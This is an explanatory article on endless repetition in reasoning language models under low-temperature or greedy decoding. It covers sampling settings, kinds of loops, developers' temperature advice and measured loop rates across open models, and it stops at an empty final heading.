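# Endless repetition in reasoning language models decoded at low temperature

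## How a reasoning model chooses its next token, and what counts as a loop

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, its step-by-step working in ordinary prose, before it answers. Sometimes the model starts repeating itself partway through, and it may continue until it reaches its token budget, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) allowed in a response. This happens most often when the software always or nearly always picks the most likely next token, so several developers tell users to keep some randomness in the choice.

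Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They gave OpenThinker3-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and chose the most likely token at every step. In the problem, the letters A to L are randomly grouped into six pairs, each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and the words are sorted. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model found the correct expression for the number of pairings, 12!/(2^6 × 6!), then repeatedly explained, in slightly different words, how a pair becomes a word. It moved on, restated the question a few times and turned to the pairs containing G, but ended up endlessly writing "the word is the same as the pair sorted" and close variants. A larger model that took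 over just before this final loop did not get stuck.

OpenThinker3-1.5B learned its style of working from that larger model, QwQ-32B, through distillation, in which one model (the teacher) writes out solutions and another, usually smaller model (the student) learns to predict them token by token. The other common way to make a reasoning model is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

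### Temperature and the other decoding settings

At each step, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The decoding software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Temperature (T) is a number that reshapes the probabilities before the pick. If the model gives token i the probability p_i, the software draws from new probabilities q_i:

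```
q_i = p_i^(1/T) / (sum over all tokens j of p_j^(1/T))
```

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) instead divides every logit by T before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each p_i to the power 1/T and renormalizing, because p_i is proportional to the exponential of its logit and the constant of proportionality cancels.

Suppose only two tokens are in play, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

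| Setting | First token | Second token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| T = 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| T = 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a 60 to 40 preference becomes a certainty. It is the limit of the formula as T goes to 0. The last column gives the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are and equals minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely and near zero when one token has almost all the probability.

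Cohere's *Temperature*, a documentation page for developers, recommends values below 1 for tasks that have a correct answer, which include mathematics problems, but lists repetition as a sign that the temperature may be too low. *CTRL* (2019) argues that when a model already ranks the right token first, a random draw can only do harm. A low temperature also makes output more reproducible, which Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, want for debugging and for deployments that require it. In practice, even greedy decoding is only approximately reproducible. When Pipis and colleagues ran QwQ-32B greedily five times from the same half-finished solution, they got two different continuations.

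Temperature leaves every token some chance of being chosen, but two other settings exclude some tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from those. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two, and top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first three. The number of tokens top-p keeps changes from step to step, since one token may reach the threshold when the probability is concentrated, while hundreds may be needed when it is spread out.

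Penalties act on the scores instead. *CTRL* introduced the repetition penalty, which discounts the score of any token the model has already generated, and found that a strength of about 1.2 gave a good balance with greedy decoding. A presence penalty subtracts the same fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared, no matter how often. A frequency penalty subtracts more each time a token recurs.

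Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it can change the effect of a repetition penalty that divides the logits of used tokens. Suppose a used token has a logit of 2 and a fresh one has a logit of 1. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives 1.67, so the used token still ranks higher. If both logits are raised by 10, dividing 12 by 1.2 gives 10, and the fresh token ranks higher at 11. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) studies this multiplicative form and reports that subtractive penalties do not have this problem. A repetition penalty of 1.2 can therefore differ in strength between models.

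### Textual loops, semantic loops and non-termination

The AIME trace contains two kinds of repetition. It ends in a textual loop, which repeats the same words many times. The earlier passage, where the model kept re-deriving one fact in new sentences, is a semantic loop, which repeats the same idea or failed step in varying words. Non-termination is separate from both and means that a response reaches its token budget without finishing, whether or not it repeats anything exactly.

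Textual loops are the easiest to count, though the count depends on the threshold. Pipis and colleagues call a response looping if some 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive tokens) appears in it at least 20 times. They set a strict threshold because sound mathematical working also repeats itself. When they loosened it to a 10-gram appearing 10 times, QwQ-32B's apparent loop rate under greedy decoding rose from 4% to 49%, and nearly all the extra cases they inspected by hand were false alarms, such as a solution that legitimately carries the same algebraic expression from line to line. Varying the required number of repetitions around the stricter setting changed the loop rates much less and left the ranking of the models the same.

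In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) divide repetition by content into numerical loops, which are cycles of digits, as in a long division that never ends, and statement loops, which are repeated sentences. To find semantic loops, they represent each sentence by the model's internal activations, group similar sentences into clusters, and follow the sequence of clusters, which can start cycling while the sentences still differ in wording. Semantic loops have no threshold as simple as a count of 30-grams, so a study of textual loops will miss a response that uses its whole token budget restating one idea in new words.

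A model can leave a semantic loop, as it did in the AIME trace when it briefly went on to something else. A model can also loop after it has reached an answer. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, often presents its answer and then repeats indefinitely that it will now produce the answer in plain text.

Non-termination is the loosest category of the three. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running small thinking models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, that on a fair number of prompts never closed their reasoning and so never answered. The evaluators had to force the reasoning to end after 32,000 tokens, and without a cap like this the benchmark scores were near zero. The report offers the suspicion that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*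 (2026), attributes the problem to poor checking, in which the model does not recognise that it has already reached a correct answer and keeps deliberating. Neither explanation requires the text to repeat. In *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026), runs that hit the maximum length were sometimes genuine reasoning and sometimes a repeated "Wait, let me continue". A figure for truncated responses can therefore include runs that were not looping. A larger token budget would let some of those runs reach an answer, but it would only lengthen the loops.

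### Repetition before reasoning models

Language models looped long before reasoning models existed. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters, continue 5,000 openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced repetitive continuations 73.66% of the time, compared with 0.66% for sampling at T = 0.9 and 0.28% for human text. They also noticed that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable.

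They attributed the problem to maximising probability. People avoid stating the obvious, so human writing regularly uses less predictable words, and text built by always choosing the most likely word does not resemble it. They thought larger models with the same training objective were unlikely to fix this.

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) attributed repetition to the model. They found that 43% of n-grams in greedy continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text, and took this as a sign that the learned probabilities are wrong. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token. Unlikelihood training adds a second term, −log(1 − p(c)), for each unwanted token c, which shrinks as the model gives c less probability. The unwanted tokens are ones that already appeared in the context or that would complete a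 repeated n-gram. Models trained this way repeated much less under the same greedy decoding, so repetition can be reduced without changing the decoding rule. The result leaves open Holtzman and colleagues' point about dullness, since the most probable text may be bland even when it never loops. Researchers have since disagreed in the same way about whether the model or the decoding rule is to blame for repetition in reasoning models.

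Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the feedback directly. They gave a 750-million-parameter model a sentence repeated up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability it assigned to each token in each copy. They used 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and a random-word generator. More than 90% of tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off, even for the random strings, which the model would not have learned to repeat from its training text. They rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with.

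That last finding explains why greedy decoding is so prone to repetition, since it writes sentences to which the model assigns high probability. On this account, sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences, which reinforce themselves more weakly, and because a random draw can break the repetition before it is strongly reinforced.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, examined whether repetition originates in the training data. They sorted each of five text collections by how often word pairs recur within a passage, cut it into six portions, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each portion. Models trained on more repetitive data produced more repetitive greedy output, amplifying the repetition more than tenfold. Because some other property of repetitive text could explain this correlation, they also trained models that could not attend to a random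 share of the repeated phrases, and these models repeated much less.

### Why loops faded, and why they came back

By 2023, larger models and instruction tuning seemed to have reduced repetition, but not eliminated it. Size helped somewhat. In a family of open models called OPT, Li and colleagues saw repetition drop sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then level off, with the 66-billion-parameter model still repeating a good deal. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of requests and responses, seems to have helped more. In the output of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 47.79% of word pairs were repeats before tuning and 15.08% after tuning on Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset. When the team instead tuned the model on request-response pairs built from Wikipedia text, which contain about twice as much repetition as Alpaca, the figure rose to 54.10%, so the request-and-response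 format evidently wasn't what reduced repetition. The comparison can't establish by itself that repetition in the training data is the cause, because the two datasets also differ in other ways, but it fits the rest of the team's evidence. In 2025, Ginart and colleagues wrote that recent chat models largely do without a repetition penalty, even under greedy decoding.

Then developers began training models on long chains of thought. In a good chain of thought, the model restates the problem, rechecks a result, or abandons an approach and starts again. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for the return of severe looping. Steps that return to an earlier point are easy to imitate, and the training text is now full of them, whereas the next real step in a proof may be hard to learn. An instruction-tuned model has fewer such steps to fall back on. The explanation doesn't fit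 their results perfectly, because two of the instruction-tuned models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, also loop, though less than their reasoning counterparts.

The link to the older work is also partly an extrapolation, because Li and colleagues counted repeated word pairs, and a trace that backtracks may repeat an idea without repeating a phrase.

Duan and colleagues provide better support with LoopBench, their set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The open reasoning models produced statement loops in 4% to 45% of responses, while the base and instruction-tuned models did so in under 3%. But the base and instruction-tuned models fell into numerical loops about as often as the reasoning models did, so a habit of backtracking cannot explain cycling digits.

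## What model developers report and recommend

The best-known advice on temperature for reasoning models comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that released DeepSeek-R1 for public download in January 2025. In the model card, the notes published with the model, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, ideally 0.6, "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Other developers have since warned against low temperatures too, but the values they recommend have risen towards 1.0, and some no longer let users set the temperature.

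### DeepSeek-R1

The card doesn't separate the two faults, but DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), connects repetition with the low end of the temperature range. When DeepSeek's researchers evaluated models with long outputs, they found that greedy decoding gave higher repetition rates and "significant variability across different checkpoints" (copies of the model saved partway through training). In the second round of reinforcement learning, they lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text.

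They therefore evaluated the finished models at T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.95 and a limit of 32,768 tokens. They generated several responses to each question and reported the average share of correct responses. They used 64 responses per question on the AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 8 on one of the coding benchmarks.

Sampling also lets evaluators average scores over many responses, which is useful even for a model that never loops. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so getting one more problem wrong lowers a greedy score by 3.3 points, and a second greedy run would mostly reproduce the same answers. Sampled scores vary too, but averaging more responses makes them more stable. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that runs of the same model differed by more than 3 points with 16 or fewer responses per question, and that 64 responses were enough to reproduce DeepSeek's published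 scores to within about 1 point. Repetition and unstable scores thus both gave DeepSeek reason to give up greedy evaluation.

DeepSeek's remark about repetition is the closest any of this advice comes to a reported comparison. But DeepSeek gives no rates, so readers can't tell whether greedy decoding made a rare fault slightly more common or ruined a large share of the responses.

On the model card, DeepSeek also lists "endless repetition" among the faults of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model trained by reinforcement learning alone. It first fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, partly to deal with those faults. DeepSeek therefore seems to have thought that training, and not only decoding settings, could reduce repetition. The evidence for this is thin, since the paper's introduction mentions poor readability and language mixing as R1-Zero's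 problems but not repetition.

The advice spread quickly. In its notes to the May 2025 version of the model, DeepSeek says its website and app use a temperature of 0.6. NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1* page reproduces DeepSeek's recommendations word for word, and *Light-R1*, citing DeepSeek, describes 0.6 as the common setting for models of this kind. All of this goes back to a single developer's observation, so the repetition is little evidence that anyone has tested the advice well.

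### Qwen's move from 0.6 to 1.0

Alibaba's Qwen team gave nearly the same advice in 2025. In its model cards for QwQ-32B and the thinking mode of Qwen3, it recommends T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95, and advises against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetition. It also suggests an optional presence penalty of up to 2 to reduce repetition, though this can cause occasional language mixing and slightly worse performance.

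The arithmetic of the penalty suggests where that side effect might come from. At T = 1, a presence penalty of 1.5 cuts a used token's odds against an equally scored unused token from 1 to 1 to about 0.22 to 1 (e^−1.5). At T = 0.6, the odds fall to about 0.08 to 1, provided the software subtracts the penalty before dividing by the temperature. After several thousand tokens of reasoning, most of the common words in the model's working language have already appeared and carry the penalty, while words in another language mostly don't. The penalty also does little to stop a loop that has already formed, because it doesn't grow with each repetition.

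Researchers outside the companies have followed a developer's suggestion to avoid greedy decoding with long thinking traces. For *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), the team sampled at T = 0.7, left top-p at 1.0, and allowed 38,912 tokens per response.

On the card for the 27-billion-parameter model in the later Qwen3.6 family, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 for general tasks in thinking mode and 0.6 for precise coding, such as web development. With thinking switched off, it recommends 0.7. Except in coding, the mode meant for careful reasoning therefore has the higher temperature, whereas older advice, such as that in Cohere's documentation, reserved low temperatures for questions with a correct answer.

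On this card, Qwen combines a temperature of 1.0 with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 20, so the software samples from at most the 20 most probable tokens, and often from far fewer. These cut-offs remove the improbable tokens most likely to derail a sentence without changing the relative probabilities of those that remain. That may be part of why Qwen can recommend a temperature at which DeepSeek saw incoherence during training, although the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

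The higher temperature does not appear to have made penalties unnecessary. For general thinking tasks, Qwen sets the presence penalty to 0 on the 27-billion-parameter model but to 1.5 on a sibling, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at the same temperature. Repetition may be a bigger problem in the sibling, though the settings alone can't establish that. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a post on Qwen's repository, PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the recommendations in two sections of the sibling's model card are inconsistent.

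### Google's warning, and its removal of the setting

Google strongly recommends in its *Gemini 3 developer guide* leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 for every Gemini 3 model. It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Google says that earlier models often benefited from an adjusted temperature, but that it optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for the default.

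This warning is broader than DeepSeek's because it covers every temperature below 1.0, including the 0.6 that DeepSeek and Qwen had been recommending. But Google says only that loops "may" occur, and it doesn't say whether the risk is noticeable at 0.9 or begins only close to greedy decoding.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, Google then stopped recommending temperature, top-p and top-k settings for all Gemini 3 models and told developers to delete them from their requests. It advised developers who wanted deterministic output to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Such rules may make answers more uniform, but the software still draws each token at random.

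Google ignores all three parameters from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and in future generations it plans to reject requests that contain them. TechDevNotes (2026), a site that logs changes to developer documentation, dates this change to 21 July 2026. Google applies the policy to all future Gemini releases, which should include Gemini 4. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instruction to remove the parameters. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, custom presence and frequency penalties now produce an error. Developers can therefore no longer change the setting that Google associated with loops, or use the penalties they might have used against them.

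Keeping the temperature at the default doesn't always prevent loops. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a bug report on Google's developer forum, a user describes responses to logic and coding problems that run to the token limit without an answer, and estimates that this happens about 3% to 5% of the time. In one example, the model checked its solution against one integer after another, reaching 67,108,863 and then 67,108,864, and used 15,356 thinking tokens. Because the integer changes at each step, counting identical phrases might miss part of the loop. The percentage is one user's estimate for one kind of problem, so it can't be taken as a general rate.

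### OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI

OpenAI generally doesn't let users set a temperature while its models are reasoning. According to an error message quoted by a user in the thread *GPT-5 models* on its developer forum, the model rejected a request for T = 0.2 because it supports only the default value of 1. The suggested fix was to delete the parameter. Another participant objected that a model shouldn't lack the setting just because it is a reasoning model, and complained that the presence penalty was missing too.

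In a second thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, users compiled a table of which parameters each OpenAI model accepts. They report that reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, but that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none". Users therefore cannot directly test GPT-5.2's reasoning at low temperature, because they can lower the temperature only when reasoning is off.

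Anthropic appears to have made the same change with Claude Opus 4.7. A developer who had worked through Anthropic's migration guide wrote in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* that setting temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default now returns an error. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, instead says that the parameters are no longer supported and will be ignored, perhaps because OpenRouter drops them before forwarding the request. Either way, the user can't lower the temperature.

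Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a narrower restriction. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that the model rejects requests with the temperature set to 0, so the evaluators had to leave the parameter out and accept that answers would vary between runs. They also used Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 to grade answers, which is consistent with the forum account that Anthropic introduced its restriction in the next version.

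| Model | Temperature for reasoning | Can the user lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.5 to 0.7, ideally 0.6 | Yes |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen3 | 0.6 | Yes, with a warning against greedy decoding |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.0, or 0.6 for precise coding | Yes |
| Gemini 3 | 1.0 | Yes at first, with a warning about loops |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Fixed by Google | No, Google ignores the value |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | No, the request fails |
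| Claude Opus 4.7 | Fixed by Anthropic | No |
| Kimi K2.6 | Not specified in the study | Not to 0 |

A fixed temperature isn't in itself evidence that low temperatures cause loops, because a company might fix it to have fewer settings to support or to give every customer the behaviour it tested. OpenAI doesn't mention repetition in its error message. Among the companies that have locked the temperature, Google is the only one with an explicit warning about loops in this evidence, and it gave that warning while users could still change the setting.

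Liquid AI, which builds small models for phones and laptops, recommends a low temperature for its small thinking models, which it trained specifically to avoid loops. Qwen recommends 0.6 for precise coding. These exceptions make it hard to read developers' advice as a general rule that reasoning needs a temperature near 1.

### How much weight the advice can bear

DeepSeek, Qwen and Google each associate loops with low temperature. The association is probably real for the models they were describing, since developers see far more of their models' output than anyone else does and gain nothing by inventing a fault. However, their advice doesn't include a measured comparison of temperatures. A recommended temperature is often just the one the developer used for its published benchmarks, so the recommendation doesn't show that other temperatures are bad. DeepSeek, for example, says on its model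 card that users should adopt its settings "to achieve the expected performance".

Greedy decoding doesn't fail in every outside comparison. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 60 items from ProsQA, a set of logic questions. The model scored 95.0% with greedy decoding and averaged 97.2% over three samples at T = 0.6, a difference of little more than one question. The average length of the chains of thought was almost the same, 2,800 with greedy decoding and 2,724 with sampling. If many greedy responses had looped endlessly, the greedy average would have been much higher. In a second test, with Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't a reasoning model, sampling made the chains 15% to 20% longer and slightly less accurate. Both tests used small samples, and the ProsQA chains were much shorter than DeepSeek's budget of 32,768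 tokens, so loops had less room to develop. *Light-R1* states that models with long chains of thought generally do better with sampling. The distilled model's slightly higher score with sampling agrees with this, but the model also did well on this task with greedy decoding.

A recommended temperature may also simply match the one the developer used in training. The method behind DeepSeek-R1, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows why greedy decoding could never be that temperature. For each question the model writes a group of 16 responses, and each response i receives a reward r_i. The training software then computes an advantage:

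```
A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)
```

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Under greedy decoding, all 16 responses would be practically identical and earn the same reward, so the numerator would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the comparison. Developers who use this method therefore have to sample with some randomness. A user who then decodes greedily is using a decoding method that the model was not trained with.

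The mismatch grows over a long response. If a chain of thought contains 100 steps at which the model gives one token a 60% probability and another 40%, sampling picks the less likely token about 40 times at T = 1, 34 times at T = 0.6 and 12 times at T = 0.2. Greedy decoding never picks it. The chance that a training sample at T = 1 never picks the less likely token at any of these steps is 0.6^100, or less than 1 in 10^22, so reinforcement learning would practically never have rewarded or corrected such a response. Sampling at T = 0.6 produces responses much closer to those the model was trained on.

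Google says it optimised Gemini 3 for the default temperature, which fits this explanation, though it doesn't describe the training. DeepSeek's numbers fit loosely, since its researchers trained at T = 1 and then at 0.7, but recommend 0.6. The card recommends the same range of 0.5 to 0.7 for the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, but the explanation is weaker for them. DeepSeek made these models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 fixed samples, so the only sampling temperature involved was the one used to generate the samples with the teacher model.

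If a training mismatch is the main cause, the developers' warnings apply to running a model outside the conditions it was trained for. They would then be much weaker evidence against sharpened sampling in general, because a developer could train a model to work at a lower temperature. The recommendations don't establish whether a mismatch is the main cause, because they aren't accompanied by an experiment that varies training and decoding temperature separately.

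### Why user reports are hard to interpret

When a user reports endless repetition, there are often several possible causes besides the temperature. One is quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. The rounding changes the logits slightly, which can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens and send greedy decoding down a different path from that point on. If a heavily quantised copy loops at a low temperature, the user's report alone can't show whether the full-precision model would have done the same.

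A reasoning model may also behave oddly if its chat template is wrong. The template is the fixed text that marks where the user's request ends and the model's turn begins. In its model card for the original R1, DeepSeek tells users not to add a system prompt. It also tells them to force each response to begin with the marker that opens the model's thinking, because the model sometimes skipped its reasoning and did worse as a result. DeepSeek dropped both requirements with the May 2025 update. The correct instructions therefore depend on the version of R1, and two people who say they ran R1 at temperature 0.6 may have given the model different inputs.

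Developers also caution users about the inference engine, the program that runs the model and picks its tokens. DeepSeek warned that Transformers, a widely used software library, did not yet directly support R1. DeepSeek had also changed the configuration and tokenizer files of the distilled models, and asked users to keep its versions. Qwen notes on its Qwen3.6 model cards that support for sampling parameters varies between frameworks. A user may therefore set a presence penalty of 1.5, still see loops, and conclude that penalties don't help, when the engine never applied the penalty.

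Hosted models avoid some of these problems because the company controls the weights and the engine, but they introduce others. The bug report about Gemini 3 Flash includes tests with limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, which helps to rule out a token budget that was too small. It can't show how a different temperature would have affected the same prompts. Testing that requires changing only the temperature while keeping the weights, template, engine and prompts fixed. This is practical on open models, but users of the newest Gemini releases can no longer do it.

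## How often reasoning models loop at each temperature

The developers who warn against low temperatures don't publish loop rates. Pipis and colleagues measured them for nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They drew 20 responses per problem at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, for a total of 1,200 responses per model at each temperature, and capped each response at 30,000 tokens. They kept each model's default top-k and top-p settings but used no repetition penalty, to see the effect of temperature. As before, a response counted as looping if some 30-gram appeared in it at least 20 times.

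### Greedy decoding on the AIME

| Model | How it learned to reason | Greedy responses that loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | From DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | From DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | From DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | From DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | From QwQ-32B's solutions | 30% |
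| OpenThinker3-7B | From QwQ-32B's solutions | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | From OpenAI o3-mini's solutions | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | As above, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

All nine models looped under greedy decoding, though QwQ-32B rarely did. In families with several sizes, the larger models looped less. But size explains only part of the variation, and how a model learned to reason seems to matter at least as much. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped about nine times as often as QwQ-32B, which has the same number of parameters. OpenThinker3-7B has less than a quarter as many parameters as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B but looped much less.

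The comparison between OpenThinker3 and QwQ-32B is the most informative because QwQ-32B was the teacher for the OpenThinker3 models. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and QwQ-32B in 4%, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause of loops. The comparison supports this conclusion, but it doesn't identify which errors in the student's probabilities cause the loops. It also covers only one teacher, since DeepSeek-R1 was not among the nine models.

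The plus version of the Phi-4 model is the same model after a light round of reinforcement learning, so comparing the two is a small test of whether that training affects looping. The loop rate barely changed. QwQ-32B was also trained by reinforcement learning and loops very little, but it differs from the Phi-4 models in so many other ways that reinforcement learning may not be the reason.

These percentages are less precise than they would be with 1,200 independent responses. The 20 greedy responses to each problem are nearly identical, so the effective sample size is closer to 60. At that size, a loop rate of 30% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The gap between OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 2-point gap between the Phi-4 models is too small to distinguish from chance.

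Two instruction-tuned relatives, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, barely looped, even though Pipis and colleagues lowered the looping threshold for instruction-tuned models to 10 repetitions because their responses are shorter. But the two models' budgets were only about 14,000 and 3,000 tokens, which left them less room to loop.

### Raising the temperature

In all nine models, looping became rarer as the temperature rose and had largely disappeared at the higher settings. Pipis and colleagues plot this decline but give exact rates only for greedy decoding.

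*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reports how often models loop across a range of temperatures, but for two small models that don't reason, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Each model was given 40 prompts and generated three 200-token continuations per prompt at each temperature.

| Temperature | GPT-2 continuations ending in a loop | Pythia-160M continuations ending in a loop |
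|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 6% or less | 6% or less |
| 0.9 and above | 0% | 0% |

Most of the decline happens between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7. These numbers come from short continuations by old models, so they don't apply to a reasoning model that can write 30,000 tokens, but they show how sharp the decline can be.

A response that doesn't loop may still be wasteful. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students' responses hardly ever looped, but they were still substantially longer than those of their teacher, QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues took OpenThinker3-1.5B's response to the AIME problem about pairs of letters, cut it just before its final loop, and had the student and the teacher each continue it 50 times, for 2,000 tokens each time. GPT-5 then checked each continuation for at least one of the insights needed to solve the problem.

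| Temperature | Student continuations with an insight | Teacher continuations with an insight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

The higher temperature helped the student somewhat, but the student remained far behind a teacher reading the same text. This comparison covers a single point in one problem, chosen because the student had got stuck there. It suggests that sampling can end a loop without making the response much better because the student gives little probability to the steps that would advance the solution, so a random draw usually picks something else.

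### Hard problems, easy problems and science questions

Loops were more common on problems the model solved less often. For each model, Pipis and colleagues ranked the 15 problems of each exam by the model's accuracy at T = 0.8, then pooled the five easiest and the five hardest from the four exams. Ranking at T = 0.8 was sensible, since at T = 0 a problem could look hard merely because the model looped on it. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of responses to the hard problems and 13% of responses to the easy ones. Its overall rate of 30% implies about 26% for the 20 problems in between, so the rate appears to rise steadily with difficulty.

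Models may loop more often on hard problems only because the solutions are longer, which gives a loop more places to start. If the risk of entering a loop were the same for every token, a rise in the loop rate from 13% to 51% would require about five times as much text. That difference in length is plausible between an easy and a hard contest problem under a budget of 30,000 tokens. Separating the effect of length from that of difficulty would require comparing the risk per token, which can't be determined from the loop rates alone.

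The Phi-4 models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. After reading the responses, Pipis and colleagues attribute this to the models repeatedly stating a plain-text answer once they have found it, a stage they reach more often when the problem is easy. They call the explanation preliminary, and note that these models were trained on o3-mini's output while the others were trained on output from DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen models. Some of the looping responses already contain the answer, so the loop rate does not measure how often a model fails.

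The main results also held outside contest mathematics. Pipis and colleagues repeated the test with the Qwen and OpenThinker3 groups on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They drew four responses per question at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Smaller models again looped more than larger ones, and students again looped more than their teacher.

### How the definition changes the rates

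Pipis and colleagues recounted their greedy AIME responses under several definitions.

| Model | 30-gram, 20 times | 30-gram, 60 times | 10-gram, 40 times | 10-gram, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% | 77% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% | 52% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% | 41% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% | 38% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% | 16% | 72% |
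| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% | 6% | 49% |

The loosest definition, in the last column, inflates the loop rates and also changes the ranking of the models. It gives OpenThinker3-7B a higher loop rate than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, although under the strict definition the larger model's rate is nearly four times that of the smaller one. The strict ranking is more reliable because nearly all the extra cases that the team inspected were harmless reuse of an expression.

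Requiring 60 repetitions instead of 20 hardly changes the smallest model's loop count but removes two-fifths of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's loops. The removed responses must have started looping late or repeated a long passage. A 600-token passage fits into 30,000 tokens only 50 times, so it can't reach 60 repetitions. A 2,000-token argument fits at most 15 times, so a model repeating it wouldn't be counted as looping even at the standard threshold of 20. The larger models' loops may therefore be somewhat undercounted if those models tend to repeat longer passages.

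Repetition can also go uncounted when the wording changes. In another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a mistake that forced the last digit to be 0, noticed the contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake. It repeated this several times before a different mistake let it move on. Six or seven rounds in changing words would not count as a loop under any definition in the table that requires 20 or more repetitions.

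### LoopBench

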